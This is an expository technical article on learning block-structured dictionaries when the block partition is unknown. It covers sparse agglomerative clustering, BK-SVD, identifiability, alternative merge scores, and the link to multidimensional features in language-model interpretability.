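# Learning block-structured dictionaries when the block partition is unknown

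## What is learned when the blocks of a dictionary are unknown?

Dictionary learning finds a shared set of directions such that each item in a dataset is a weighted sum of only a few of them. An item is a list of numbers, which may represent an image patch, a sensor recording or the internal activity of a neural network. In the block-structured version, the directions come in small groups, or blocks, and an item uses or ignores each block as a whole. Sometimes an engineer knows the blocks beforehand. Otherwise, the method has to learn both the directions and their grouping from the data.

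### Atoms, codes and blocks

The directions, which researchers call atoms, are the columns of a matrix $D$, the dictionary, and by convention each has length one. Suppose the data vectors have two entries and the dictionary has the three atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The vector (3, 4) equals 3 times the first atom plus 4 times the second, but it also equals 5 times the third. A list of weights that produces the vector is called a code, so (3, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 5) are both codes for (3, 4). There are infinitely many others, because the three weights have to satisfy only two equations. Researchers usually prefer sparse codes, meaning those with few nonzero entries, and so would choose (0, 0, 5). This choice assumes that few causes were at work in each item, which is a poor assumption for some data.

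Suppose every vector in a three-dimensional dataset lies on one of two planes through the origin. The floor contains all vectors whose third entry is zero and is spanned by the atoms (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The wall contains all vectors whose first entry is zero and is spanned by the atoms (0, 0.6, 0.8) and (0, −0.8, 0.6). The vector (3, 4, 0) has the code (3, 4, 0, 0), and (0, −1, 7) has the code (0, 0, 5, 5). Both codes have two nonzero entries out of four, and these entries come in fixed pairs because atoms 1 and 2 are used together, as are atoms 3 and 4. Each pair is a block, and the partition assigns every atom to exactly one block.

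A code is k-block-sparse if its nonzero entries lie in at most k blocks. Kong and Lucey (2015), in *On the Uniqueness of Group Sparse Coding*, give the example of the vector [1, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 3, 0, 0], divided into five consecutive pairs. Two pairs are active, [1, 2] and [0, 3]. The second is active because a block is inactive only when all its entries are zero. The number of active blocks also depends on the partition. If the first, second and eighth entries were in three different pairs, the same vector would be 3-block-sparse instead of 2-block-sparse.

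In three dimensions, the floor and the wall meet in a line. A vector on that line, such as (0, 2, 0), belongs to both planes, so no method can determine which block produced it. In four or more dimensions, two planes can meet only at the origin, and then no nonzero vector belongs to both. *Block-Sparse Recovery via Convex Optimization* (2011) makes it a general requirement that the subspaces be disjoint, meaning that any two meet only at the origin, because otherwise one cannot always recover which blocks took part in a signal.

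### The joint problem

Engineers had good reasons to want block structure before anyone applied it to neural networks. Rosenblum, Zelnik-Manor and Eldar (2010), in *Dictionary Optimization for Block-Sparse Representations*, list face recognition, motion segmentation and gene expression among the areas where data lie near a small number of subspaces. Earlier block methods, they note, typically took the dictionary and its blocks as given. Their own problem leaves both open. Put $L$ signals side by side as the columns of a matrix $X$, put their codes side by side as the columns of $\Theta$, and let $d$ be a list with one block number for each atom. Then solve

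$$\min_{D,\,d,\,\Theta}\ \|X - D\Theta\|_F \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\Theta_i\|_{0,d}\le k \ \text{for every signal } i,\qquad |d_j|\le s \ \text{for every block } j.$$

The objective is to minimise the Frobenius norm of the error $X - D\Theta$, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The first constraint limits each signal to at most $k$ active blocks, and the second limits each block to at most $s$ atoms. When $s = 1$, every atom is its own block and the problem becomes ordinary dictionary learning.

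The names of the neighbouring problems are easy to confuse, and they differ only in what the user supplies.

| Problem | Dictionary $D$ | Partition $d$ | Codes $\Theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding | given | none (single atoms) | sought |
| Ordinary dictionary learning | sought | none (single atoms) | sought |
| Block-sparse coding | given | given | sought |
| The joint problem | sought | sought | sought |

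Even when the blocks are unknown, the user must supply both $k$ and $s$. In the journal version of the paper, published under the same title, Zelnik-Manor, Rosenblum and Eldar (2012) state that without $s$, the cap on block size, the procedure would end with a single block containing all the atoms. Every signal would then use exactly one block, which satisfies the sparsity constraint and leaves every atom available for lowering the error. The user chooses $s$ based on beliefs about the data.

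Assuming block structure greatly reduces the number of atom combinations to consider, provided the partition is known. In their simulations, Rosenblum and colleagues used 60 atoms in 30 dimensions, arranged as 20 blocks of three, with two blocks active in each signal, so each signal used up to six atoms. There are about 50 million ways to choose six atoms out of 60, but only 190 ways to choose two blocks out of 20. Silva, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Blind Compressed Sensing Over a Structured Union of Subspaces*, identify this drop in the number of candidate subspaces as the major simplification that blocks bring.

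Trying out every partition is hopeless. The number of ways to divide 60 atoms into 20 blocks of three is

$$\frac{60!}{20!\,(3!)^{20}} \approx 9.35\times 10^{47}.$$

The formula follows from sequence *A064350* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which gives $(3n)!/n!$ as the number of ways to divide $3n$ items into $n$ blocks of three and put each block in order. The order inside a block does not matter here, so the formula divides by 6 for each block. Six atoms allow 10 partitions and nine atoms allow 280. For 60 atoms, a computer that checked a billion partitions per second would need around $3\times10^{31}$ years, and each check would involve fitting codes to thousands of signals. The cap $s$ also permits blocks smaller than three, which adds more candidates.

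A large count rules out enumeration, but it does not by itself make a problem hard, since many problems with astronomically many candidates have fast solutions. Rosenblum and colleagues point out that even the ordinary problem with $s = 1$ is NP-hard in general, which means that no fast exact method is known for all cases and most computer scientists expect none. So they use an approximate method, sparse agglomerative clustering (SAC), which merges atoms used to represent the same signals.

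The count of $10^{47}$ applies when the atoms are fixed and only their grouping is unknown. If the atoms can also change and all blocks have the same size, one can fix the partition at the start, with atoms 1 to 3 as the first block, atoms 4 to 6 as the second, and so on. This loses nothing, because any solution can be put in this form by renumbering its atoms. Learning the dictionary is still difficult, because the method has to place three atoms that belong together in the same three columns, and a poor start can leave it stuck with a wrong arrangement.

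### What the data can settle

Several dictionaries and partitions may fit the same data perfectly. A dictionary or partition is identifiable if any two equally good solutions differ in it only by changes on a stated list of harmless ones. Identifiability is a property of the problem, not of any algorithm, so a particular method can still fail to find an identifiable dictionary or partition. More data of the same kind and more computing power will not help if the dictionary or partition is not identifiable.

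For ordinary dictionary learning, *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) calls a solution essentially unique when every other solution can be obtained by reordering and rescaling its atoms. Fixing the atoms' length at one leaves only their order and signs undetermined. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) proves that uniqueness is typical in this setting.

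With blocks, the freedom is larger. Silva and colleagues write out the two changes that never affect the fit:

- Reordering the blocks, together with the matching parts of every code.
- Changing the basis inside a block. If $D_j$ holds the atoms of block $j$ and $\theta_j$ the matching part of a code, then for any invertible matrix $T$ the products $D_j\theta_j$ and $(D_jT)(T^{-1}\theta_j)$ are equal.

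The second is the within-block ambiguity. On the floor, replace the atoms (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) by (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6, 0). The vector (3, 4, 0) had weights 3 and 4; it now has weights 5 and 0. The plane, the reconstruction and the active block are the same, but the number of nonzero weights inside the block has dropped from two to one. The fit alone therefore doesn't determine individual atoms, such as "the second atom of block 7". It can identify at most the subspace, so a fair comparison between a learned block and a true one has to compare subspaces.

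Requiring the atoms of a block to be perpendicular and of unit length still leaves many solutions. The replacement pair on the floor meets the requirement, as does every other rotation of the original pair. Rosenblum and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that the requirement makes the solution unique up to the order of the atoms. Their algorithm does return one particular basis, because it uses a singular value decomposition, which ranks directions by how much of the data's variation they carry. This is a convenient rule for choosing a basis, but it is no evidence that whatever produced the data used the same one.

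Regrouping atoms, by contrast, can worsen the fit. If atom 1 is paired with atom 3 and atom 2 with atom 4, (3, 4, 0) needs two blocks. The mistake is detectable if the rule allows only one block per signal. If the rule allows two, every code is permitted because there are only two blocks in total, and all three ways of pairing the four atoms fit equally well. Whether the partition is identifiable therefore depends on the caps and on which blocks occur together in the data. For blocks of one known size, Kong and Lucey prove that, under a condition on the dictionary, the two changes listed above are the only remaining ambiguities.

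### Features that fill a plane

Most of the recent interest in these questions comes from interpretability research, which tries to work out what neural networks compute internally. At each layer, a language model represents each word or word fragment of its input as a long vector of numbers called an activation. For several years, the leading working assumption was that a concept corresponds to a single direction in activation space and an activation is a sum of a few such directions. This is the ordinary dictionary model, in which every block has size one.

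Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found concepts that language models do not represent along a single direction. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the activations for the seven days of the week lie around a circle in calendar order, as do those for the twelve months. The circle lies in a plane, so locating a day takes two coordinates in that plane, and neither coordinate is a concept of its own. A multidimensional feature in this sense is something a network represents by position within a subspace of two or more dimensions.

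Two numbers can also describe two separate features rather than one, so Engels and colleagues needed a test to distinguish these cases. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or parts that never occur together. Otherwise, it is irreducible. Latitude and longitude might be independent parts, while dog breeds, each with its own direction, might be parts that never occur together. Real activations never satisfy these definitions exactly, so in practice the test measures a degree of reducibility, which the researchers say may be subjective.

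They also checked whether the models use the circles. Given prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. The researchers then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, so having a circle does not guarantee that a model can calculate with it.

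Researchers disagree about how much a position on the circle means. Engels and colleagues found that phrases like "very early on Monday" shift the activation towards Sunday, and took this to suggest that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the test, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, and found shifts of at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather caused shifts of similar size. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the circle consists of seven separate states with nothing meaningful in between. The dispute matters for interpreting the coordinates inside the block, but makes little difference to finding the block, since seven points around a circle span a plane just as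 a full ring does.

The standard tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns a dictionary from another network's activations. Its encoder multiplies an activation by a matrix and sets negative results to zero, which gives the code. Each coordinate of the code is called a latent. The decoder rebuilds the activation by multiplying the code by the dictionary, which has one atom per latent. Training adjusts both matrices to keep the rebuilt activation close to the original and the number of active latents small. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, treat this as a form of sparse coding. The main practical difference is that the encoder computes a code in one pass, while older sparse coding algorithms run a new search for each signal.

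An SAE cannot mark several latents as parts of one feature. It can reconstruct a circle accurately by using different latents for different parts of it, but then no entry in its list of features represents the whole circle. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example using the months in Mistral 7B. They picked out 77 SAE latents that respond to the names of months, and the 12 most important accounted for 28% of the activity within that set. In their own model, which learns groups of directions, they picked out 8 groups, and two of them accounted for 67%. The comparison is mainly illustrative, because the first percentage is based on latent activations and the second on the lengths of group vectors.

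Weekdays and months are easy to study because their members are known. A researcher can collect sentences for each of the seven days, average the activations for each day and look for the plane that contains the averages. Most of what a network represents has no such list. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) found low-dimensional features for the lighting and shadows in a scene in the vision model DINOv3, although nobody had specified in advance a set of values to average over. It used block-sparse featurizers, which are autoencoders that switch whole blocks of latents on and off, so an entire colour circle can switch on as one atom (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026, *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*). *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the ordinary SAE is the special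 case with blocks of size one. Similarly, ordinary dictionary learning is the joint problem with $s = 1$.

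## How do sparse codes show which atoms belong together?

When a signal uses a block, it normally uses most of the block's atoms. Atoms from the same block should therefore appear in the codes of the same signals, even if the coding method ignores blocks. Zelnik-Manor and colleagues find the partition with a method called SAC, which counts these shared appearances. The dictionary stays fixed during SAC, and a separate step then updates the atoms.

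### Merging atoms by shared use

SAC needs the signals, the dictionary, the number of blocks per signal $k$ and the size cap $s$. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Put every atom in a block of its own.
2. Compute a code with $k\times s$ nonzero entries for each signal.
3. For each block $j$, list the signals that use it. Call this list $\omega_j$.
4. Consider all pairs of blocks with at most $s$ atoms between them, and merge the pair whose lists have the most signals in common. The new block's list contains every signal that was on either list.
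5. Repeat step 4 until every possible merge would exceed the cap.
6. Compute new codes with at most $k$ blocks per signal.

Step 2 allows $k\times s$ nonzero entries because a signal made from $k$ blocks of $s$ atoms can need that many. It uses orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP), which builds a code one atom at a time. OMP first picks the atom most closely aligned with the signal. After each pick, it refits the weights of all the atoms chosen so far, subtracts their weighted sum from the signal, and picks the atom most closely aligned with what remains. Step 6 uses block orthogonal matching pursuit, which picks a whole block each time.

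The aim of the merging is to make the total number of active blocks, added up over all signals, as small as possible. Counting signal by signal gives the same total as counting block by block:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{L}\|\Theta_i\|_{0,d}=\sum_{j}|\omega_j|.$$

Before blocks $a$ and $b$ merge, they contribute $|\omega_a|+|\omega_b|$ to this total. Afterwards they contribute $|\omega_a\cup\omega_b|$, the number of signals that use at least one of them. The total therefore falls by

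$$|\omega_a|+|\omega_b|-|\omega_a\cup\omega_b|=|\omega_a\cap\omega_b|,$$

which is exactly the overlap. A signal that used both blocks now counts once instead of twice, and all other signals count as before. Merging the pair with the largest overlap is thus the single merge that lowers the total most.

This example has four atoms, a cap of two, and four signals, A to D. The columns on the right give the number of active blocks in each signal.

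| Signal | Atoms used | At the start | After merging 1 and 3 | After merging 2 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1, 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 2, 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | | 7 | 5 | 4 |

Atoms 1 and 3 share two signals, atoms 2 and 4 share one, and no other pair shares any. SAC merges 1 with 3 and then 2 with 4, which lowers the total number of blocks used across the signals from 7 to 5 to 4. The example that Zelnik-Manor and colleagues give also starts at 7 and ends at 4. A total of 4 is the minimum because each of the four signals needs at least one block. Signal B uses atom 2 but not atom 4, so atoms can end up in the same block without being used by exactly the same signals.

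### When the largest overlap is the right choice

SAC never undoes a merge during a pass, so the merge that saves the most early on can rule out a better partition. Suppose five signals use atoms 1 and 2, four use atoms 1 and 3, and four use atoms 2 and 4. With each atom in its own block, the signals use a total of 26 blocks. If a block can hold at most two atoms, SAC first merges atoms 1 and 2, which reduces the total by five to 21. Merging atoms 3 and 4 then saves nothing, because no signal uses both. Pairing 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 would have saved eight and reduced the total to 18.

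When blocks can hold at most two atoms, fast exact methods can find the best partition, because the task is to pair up atoms so that the sum of the pairs' scores is as large as possible. The problem becomes NP-hard with up to three atoms per block. The proof uses a network whose points are atoms and whose links each stand for a signal that uses the two atoms it joins. A block of three then reduces the total number of active blocks by the number of links among its atoms. Finding the best partition would therefore determine whether the network splits completely into triangles, which is a known NP-hard problem.

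This matters less when the data really do have blocks. Suppose that the codes are exact, that every true block has $s$ atoms, and that a signal using a block uses all of its atoms. Let $P$ and $Q$ be pieces of two different true blocks. The overlap between their lists cannot exceed the length of either list, and each piece shares its whole list with the rest of its own block. Merging $P$ and $Q$ can therefore at best tie for the largest overlap, and only if their lists are identical. Under these conditions, SAC makes a wrong merge only if two blocks are active in exactly the same signals, and no method based only on usage can separate such blocks.

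SAC sets no minimum overlap, so it will merge two blocks that have no signal in common if the cap allows it. Zelnik-Manor and colleagues defend this by arguing that larger blocks let each signal use more atoms for the same $k$, so the next dictionary update can reduce the error further. This is reasonable if the aim is a low error. However, it also means that SAC returns blocks even for data with no block structure, so its output is not evidence that the blocks exist.

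The computation is fast. Comparing all pairs of atoms takes on the order of $LK^2$ operations for $L$ signals and $K$ atoms, and OMP takes on the order of $L((ks)^2K+2NK)$, where $N$ is the number of entries in a signal. For 5,000 signals, 60 atoms, 30 dimensions and two blocks of three atoms per signal, the two steps take about 18 million and 29 million operations, which a laptop can do in about a second.

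### A test with the true dictionary

Zelnik-Manor and colleagues tested SAC on its own by giving it the true dictionary, so that it had to recover only the partition. They drew the atoms at random, using the sizes given earlier (20 blocks of three atoms in 30 dimensions). They made 5,000 signals, each from $k$ randomly chosen blocks with random weights, and repeated the whole procedure 50 times.

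A block counted as recovered if its subspace was within a distance of 0.01 of a true block's subspace, on a scale where identical subspaces are at distance 0 and perpendicular ones at distance 1. A block with two correct atoms and one wrong one would typically be at a distance of about 0.57, so recovering a block required getting all three atoms right.

In tests with $k=2$ and varying amounts of noise, recovery climbed quickly to 100% once the signal-to-noise ratio exceeded −5 decibels, where the noise has about three times the power of the signal. The number of signals helps explain how SAC can tolerate so much noise. Each block is active in about 500 of the 5,000 signals, so with exact codes, two atoms from the same block would overlap in about 500 signals, while two atoms from different blocks would overlap in only about 26. Many codes can therefore be wrong before atoms from different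 blocks overlap as often as atoms from the same block.

Without noise, SAC recovered every block for $k$ up to 5 and failed at $k=6$. Zelnik-Manor and colleagues attribute the failure to OMP not finding the sparsest codes, and the argument about exact codes supports them. When blocks are chosen at random, two blocks are almost never active in exactly the same signals out of 5,000, so SAC would have succeeded at $k=6$ with correct codes. Atoms in the same block would have been active together in 1,500 signals, and atoms in different blocks in about 395.

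The description of this failure contains an error. The 2010 preprint and the 2012 journal version both say that OMP was set to find $k\times s=12$ nonzero entries at $k=6$, but with blocks of three the number is 18, and 12 would be correct for $k=4$. If this is only a misprint, the result stands, but if OMP did stop after 12 atoms, every code lacked at least six of the 18 atoms it needed, and the failure would come partly from this setting.

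A theoretical limit also lies close to this point. If two different codes with $ks$ nonzero entries each produce the same signal, their difference has at most $2ks$ nonzero entries and produces zero. This is impossible if every set of $2ks$ atoms is linearly independent, so codes this sparse are then unique. But at most 30 atoms can be linearly independent in 30 dimensions. Since $2ks$ is 30 at $k=5$ and 36 at $k=6$, the guarantee can hold only up to $k=5$.

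The guarantee behind this limit covers every possible signal, including very unusual ones. A signal with random weights on 18 atoms still almost certainly has only one code that sparse, because any other set of 18 atoms can reproduce only a lower-dimensional part of the same subspace. The failure therefore comes from OMP, which commits to one atom at a time and does not find that code.

At $k=6$ the partition was wrong, yet the average number of active blocks per signal still reached its lowest possible value, and the reconstruction error was nearly as low as that of a comparison method that was given the true partition. Someone working with real data would have only these two numbers and could not have told from them that the partition was wrong.

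### The bias towards frequently used atoms

In this test, all blocks had the same size and were about equally common. Real data are rarely so even, and raw overlap favours atoms that many signals use. Suppose two unrelated atoms each form their own block and each appear in 500 of 1,000 signals. By chance, they will appear together in about 250. A true pair that always appears together, but only in 100 signals, has an overlap of just 100, so SAC merges the unrelated atoms first. The argument about exact codes does not apply here, because a one-atom block is still below the size cap and has no true partner to merge with.

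One correction is to divide the overlap by the number of signals that use at least one of the two atoms. The unrelated atoms then score 250/750, or 1/3, and the true pair scores 1.

The correction changes the order of the merges but not necessarily the final partition. If these are the only four atoms and the cap is two, SAC with the original score merges the unrelated atoms first and then the true pair. With the corrected score, it would merge the true pair first and then still merge the unrelated atoms, because it has no rule for stopping earlier. Preventing the second merge also requires a minimum score.

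The order matters when codes are incomplete. Suppose a true pair is active in 100 of the 1,000 signals, and OMP selects each of its atoms in 70 of them and both in 40. A third, unrelated atom appears in 700 signals. By chance, it overlaps with each member of the pair in about 49 signals, more than the 40 the pair share. With blocks capped at two atoms, SAC therefore joins the common atom to one member of the pair and leaves the other without its partner. Dividing each overlap by the number of signals that use either atom gives 0.4 for the true pair and about 0.07 for the wrong pairs, which puts the true pair first.

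### Other ways to score a merge

*A Clustering Based Framework for Dictionary Block Structure Identification* (Eksioglu, 2011) treats the merging step as an ordinary clustering problem. Each atom gets a row of zeros and ones that marks which signals use it, and any standard method for clustering such rows can produce the partition. The user must choose how to compare two atoms and how to extend this comparison to groups of atoms.

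Eksioglu considers two scores for a pair of atoms. The first is SAC's overlap, which is the number of signals that use both atoms. The second is the Hamming similarity, which also counts the signals that use neither. The table compares these scores with the overlap divided by the number of signals that use at least one of the two atoms. All the numbers are expected values for 1,000 signals.

| Pair of atoms | Overlap | Overlap divided by union | Hamming similarity |
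|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, each in 500 signals | 250 | 0.33 | 500 |
| True pair, together in 100 signals | 100 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Unrelated, each in 10 signals | 0.1 | 0.005 | 980 |
| True pair in 500 signals, each atom missing from a random 10% of those codes | 405 | 0.82 | 910 |

The Hamming similarity corrects SAC's mistake by ranking the true pair in the second row above the common, unrelated atoms in the first. But it replaces SAC's bias towards common atoms with a bias towards rare ones. It scores two rare, unrelated atoms above a common true pair with imperfect codes, because the rare atoms are both absent from almost every signal and each shared absence counts as agreement. Of the three scores, only the overlap divided by the union ranks both true pairs above both unrelated pairs.

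The main alternative to SAC's rule for comparing groups of atoms is group average linkage, which averages the score over all pairs with one atom from each group. SAC instead counts the signals that use at least one atom from each group, so a block's overlap with other groups tends to grow as it gains atoms. Suppose the two unrelated atoms from the first row have merged, and the cap is three. Another atom, used in 200 signals, overlaps with their combined list in about 150 by chance. If its overlap with its true partner is only 120 because the codes are imperfect, SAC adds it to the wrong block. Group average linkage picks the true partner, because the average for the wrong block is only 100.

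Eksioglu compared both atom scores, using group average linkage, with SAC. The dictionary had 90 random atoms in 80 dimensions, in 30 blocks of three, and each signal used four, six or eight blocks. The experiment used only 50, 100 or 200 signals, compared with 5,000 in the earlier test. All three methods recovered every block above a certain signal-to-noise ratio, and below it both new methods recovered more blocks than SAC. The easier dictionary probably helps explain why so few signals sufficed. Even with eight blocks per signal, $2ks$ is only 48, far below the 80 dimensions. All blocks were equally common, so the experiment did not measure how well the methods handle unequal frequencies.

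*BSIK-SVD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2014) keeps SAC's cap on block size and adds a stopping rule. Its two-stage clustering can stop merging once the remaining blocks are at least a minimum distance apart. Blocks therefore no longer fill to the cap regardless of the data, but the user has to choose a suitable distance. The method also penalizes atoms that point in similar directions. Zhang and colleagues report lower errors than competing methods on synthetic data and images, which is evidence of better reconstruction but only indirect evidence of a better partition.

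### Grouping atoms by direction or by class

All of these rules rely on codes, but OMP can produce misleading ones because it tends not to use two similar atoms for the same signal, as Kumar and Sinha (2017) point out in *Correlation and Class Based Block Formation for Improved Structured Dictionary Learning*. Once OMP has picked one atom and subtracted its contribution, little remains in the direction of the other.

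For example, suppose a dictionary contains the atoms (1, 0, 0), (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0.96, 0.28), and a signal is twice the first atom plus the second, or (2.8, 0.6, 0). OMP correctly starts with the first atom, which leaves (0, 0.6, 0). The third atom's inner product with this remainder is 0.576, while the second's is only 0.36. OMP therefore picks the third atom, although the second would have completed the signal exactly. SAC then records that atoms 1 and 3 appeared together, instead of atoms 1 and 2. If this happens often enough, similar atoms end up in different blocks.

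One remedy is to keep SAC but change the coding method. Kumar and Sinha replaced OMP with least angle regression, which does not fully remove each chosen atom's direction before picking the next. Starting from the same 1,200-atom dictionary, this version produced markedly fewer closely aligned pairs of atoms.

Their main proposal does not use sparse codes. It measures the correlation between two atoms as the absolute value of their inner product, and repeatedly groups the most correlated unassigned atoms into a block. When about 20% of the atoms remain, it gradually lowers the maximum block size so that poorly matched atoms do not have to share large blocks. The grouping step needs no signals, and how often an atom is used does not affect it.

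The rule does need the atoms within a block to point in similar directions, and nothing in the definition of a block requires that. Because of the within-block ambiguity, the floor in the earlier example can be described by the basis (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), whose correlation is zero, or by the basis (1, 0, 0) and (0.8, 0.6, 0), whose correlation is 0.8. The rule could find the floor from the second basis and miss it from the first, although the data are the same. It therefore detects a property of the chosen atoms, not of the subspace. In the test of SAC, where all atoms were random, correlations within blocks would have been no higher than correlations between blocks.

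Kumar and Sinha's synthetic tests met this requirement by construction, because they made each block from one random atom and noisy copies of it. Their rule recovered every block when the average correlation within blocks was 0.7 or more. Recovery fell sharply below 0.6, a value close to the highest correlations between blocks. On similar data with an average correlation of 0.68, dictionaries learned with their rule had a reconstruction error of 0.018, compared with 0.022 for SAC. They did not report how many blocks SAC recovered on these data, so the comparison shows only which method reconstructs the signals better.

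A further variant uses class labels and only allows atoms from the same class to share a block. It is meant for classification, where a block with atoms from several classes makes the codes of those classes harder to tell apart. It needs labelled training data and cannot find a block that several classes share.

Kumar and Sinha tested these rules on speaker verification, the task of deciding whether two recordings come from the same person, using telephone speech and about 1.18 million comparisons. They report two measures, and lower is better for both. The detection cost gives most weight to false matches. The equal error rate is the error rate at the setting where false matches and missed matches are equally common.

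| Grouping rule | Detection cost | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| No blocks | 0.538 | 9.94% |
| SAC with OMP | 0.467 | 14.40% |
| SAC with least angle regression | 0.455 | 11.31% |
| Correlation, variable block size | 0.442 | 12.25% |
| Correlation within each class | 0.398 | 13.51% |

Grouping by correlation within each class had the lowest detection cost, about 15% lower than SAC with OMP. However, the dictionary without blocks had the best equal error rate, and changing only SAC's coding method improved that rate more than either correlation rule did. Kumar and Sinha chose detection cost as their main measure because it suits high-security applications, where false matches are especially harmful. Neither measure can show which partition is correct, since nobody knows the true blocks in recorded speech.

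## How are the blocks and the atoms learned together?

SAC groups the atoms of a dictionary into blocks but leaves the atoms unchanged. When the dictionary is also unknown, Zelnik-Manor and colleagues alternate between SAC and block K-SVD (BK-SVD), which adjusts the atoms to fit the signals better. BK-SVD extends K-SVD, an older algorithm for ordinary dictionary learning that updates one atom at a time.

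### Updating one atom at a time

K-SVD starts from a rough dictionary, often a random selection of the signals scaled to length one. In each round, it computes a sparse code for every signal, usually with OMP, and then goes through the atoms in turn. For each atom, it takes the signals whose codes use that atom and subtracts what the other atoms contribute to them. It then finds the single direction, with one weight per signal, that best reproduces the remainder.

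The singular value decomposition (SVD) supplies this direction. It writes any matrix $R$ as a sum

$$R=\sigma_1u_1v_1^\top+\sigma_2u_2v_2^\top+\sigma_3u_3v_3^\top+\dots$$

The $u_i$ are perpendicular directions of length one. The $v_i$ are also perpendicular and of length one, and each has one entry per signal. The singular values $\sigma_i$ are nonnegative and in decreasing order. The sum of the first $r$ terms is the best approximation to $R$ that any $r$ directions can give, and its error is the square root of the sum of the remaining $\sigma_i^2$. K-SVD keeps only the first term, so $u_1$ becomes the new atom and $\sigma_1v_1$ its new weights.

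When K-SVD updates an atom, it leaves out the signals that do not use that atom. If it included them, the SVD would give nearly all of them a nonzero weight, and the codes would no longer be sparse.

### Updating a whole block

BK-SVD applies the same idea to blocks. It first codes each signal with at most $k$ blocks, using block orthogonal matching pursuit. Let $X_{\omega_j}$ contain the signals that use block $j$, let $D_i$ hold the atoms of block $i$, and let $\Theta^{(i)}_{\omega_j}$ hold the weights of those atoms in those signals. For each block $j$, BK-SVD then does the following:

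1. Subtract the contributions of all the other blocks:
$$R_j=X_{\omega_j}-\sum_{i\neq j}D_i\,\Theta^{(i)}_{\omega_j}.$$
2. Compute the SVD of $R_j$.
3. If the block has $r$ atoms, replace them with $u_1,\dots,u_r$ and their weights with $\sigma_1v_1,\dots,\sigma_rv_r$.

The algorithm uses the new atoms and weights to compute the next block's remainder. If only two signals use a block of three atoms, $R_j$ has at most two nonzero terms, so the third atom can be dropped without loss.

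Zelnik-Manor and colleagues describe a case with two atoms in which updating them one by one does worse. Suppose, for example, that the remainder $R_j$ of a two-atom block has singular values 4, 3 and 1. Atom 2 already points along $u_1$, but its weights, $-4v_1$, have the wrong sign. K-SVD updates atom 1 first. Subtracting atom 2's negative contribution raises the amount along $u_1$ from 4 to 8, so atom 1 also becomes $u_1$, with weights $8v_1$. When K-SVD then updates atom 2, subtracting atom 1's contribution leaves −4 along $u_1$ and 3 along $u_2$. Since 4 is larger than 3, atom 2 stays as it was.

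Both atoms now point the same way. Together they contribute 8 − 4 = 4 along $u_1$, which removes the first component and leaves an error of $\sqrt{3^2+1^2}\approx3.2$. BK-SVD makes the two atoms $u_1$ and $u_2$, which removes two components and leaves an error of 1. (The published example gives atom 1 the weights $4v_1$. The two atoms would then cancel and remove nothing, but the conclusion holds once the weights are doubled.)

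K-SVD does not always end with a higher error than BK-SVD. If atom 2's weights had been $+4v_1$, atom 1 would have moved to $u_2$ and K-SVD would also have reached an error of 1. But BK-SVD finds the best subspace for the block whatever the old atoms were, as long as the other blocks and the list of signals stay fixed. It also needs fewer decompositions, 20 instead of 60 for a dictionary with 20 blocks of three atoms.

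### Alternating between grouping and updating

The full algorithm combines the two procedures:

1. Run K-SVD to get a first dictionary.
2. Run SAC on the current dictionary to get a partition.
3. Run one pass of BK-SVD with this partition.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the result stops changing.

SAC starts again from single atoms in every round, so it can undo a mistake from an earlier round. Suppose each signal lies on one of two planes in four dimensions, and the four atoms point along the coordinate axes. Atoms 1 and 2 span the first plane, and atoms 3 and 4 span the second, but an early mistake has paired atom 1 with atom 3 and atom 2 with atom 4. If each signal can use only one block, the best code for (3, 4, 0, 0) uses the block with atoms 2 and 4, which gives (0, 4, 0, 0) and an error of 3.

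More BK-SVD passes do not help. The block with atoms 1 and 3 gets signals from the first plane that have a large first entry and signals from the second plane that have a large third entry. One of the two strongest directions among these signals comes from each plane, so the SVD returns a block that still mixes the planes. The same happens with the other block.

SAC corrects the mistake in one round because its first codes ignore the blocks. OMP is allowed two atoms per signal, and it codes (3, 4, 0, 0) exactly with atoms 1 and 2. Across all signals, atoms 1 and 2 often appear together, while atoms 1 and 3 never do.

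Zelnik-Manor and colleagues run only one BK-SVD pass per round, instead of running it until it converges, because they found that this helps SAC avoid getting stuck. It probably helps because each extra pass fits the atoms more closely to the current partition, including its mistakes.

Regrouping the atoms in every round takes time. With the sizes in the earlier estimate, a BK-SVD pass takes about a third fewer operations than a round of K-SVD. But SAC also has to compute its own codes and make comparisons, so a full round takes more than twice as many operations as a round of K-SVD.

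### What the algorithm guarantees

Only the SVD update is guaranteed not to raise the error. It finds the best approximation of the remainder with $r$ directions, so the result is at least as good as the approximation given by the block's old atoms and weights, which also used $r$ directions.

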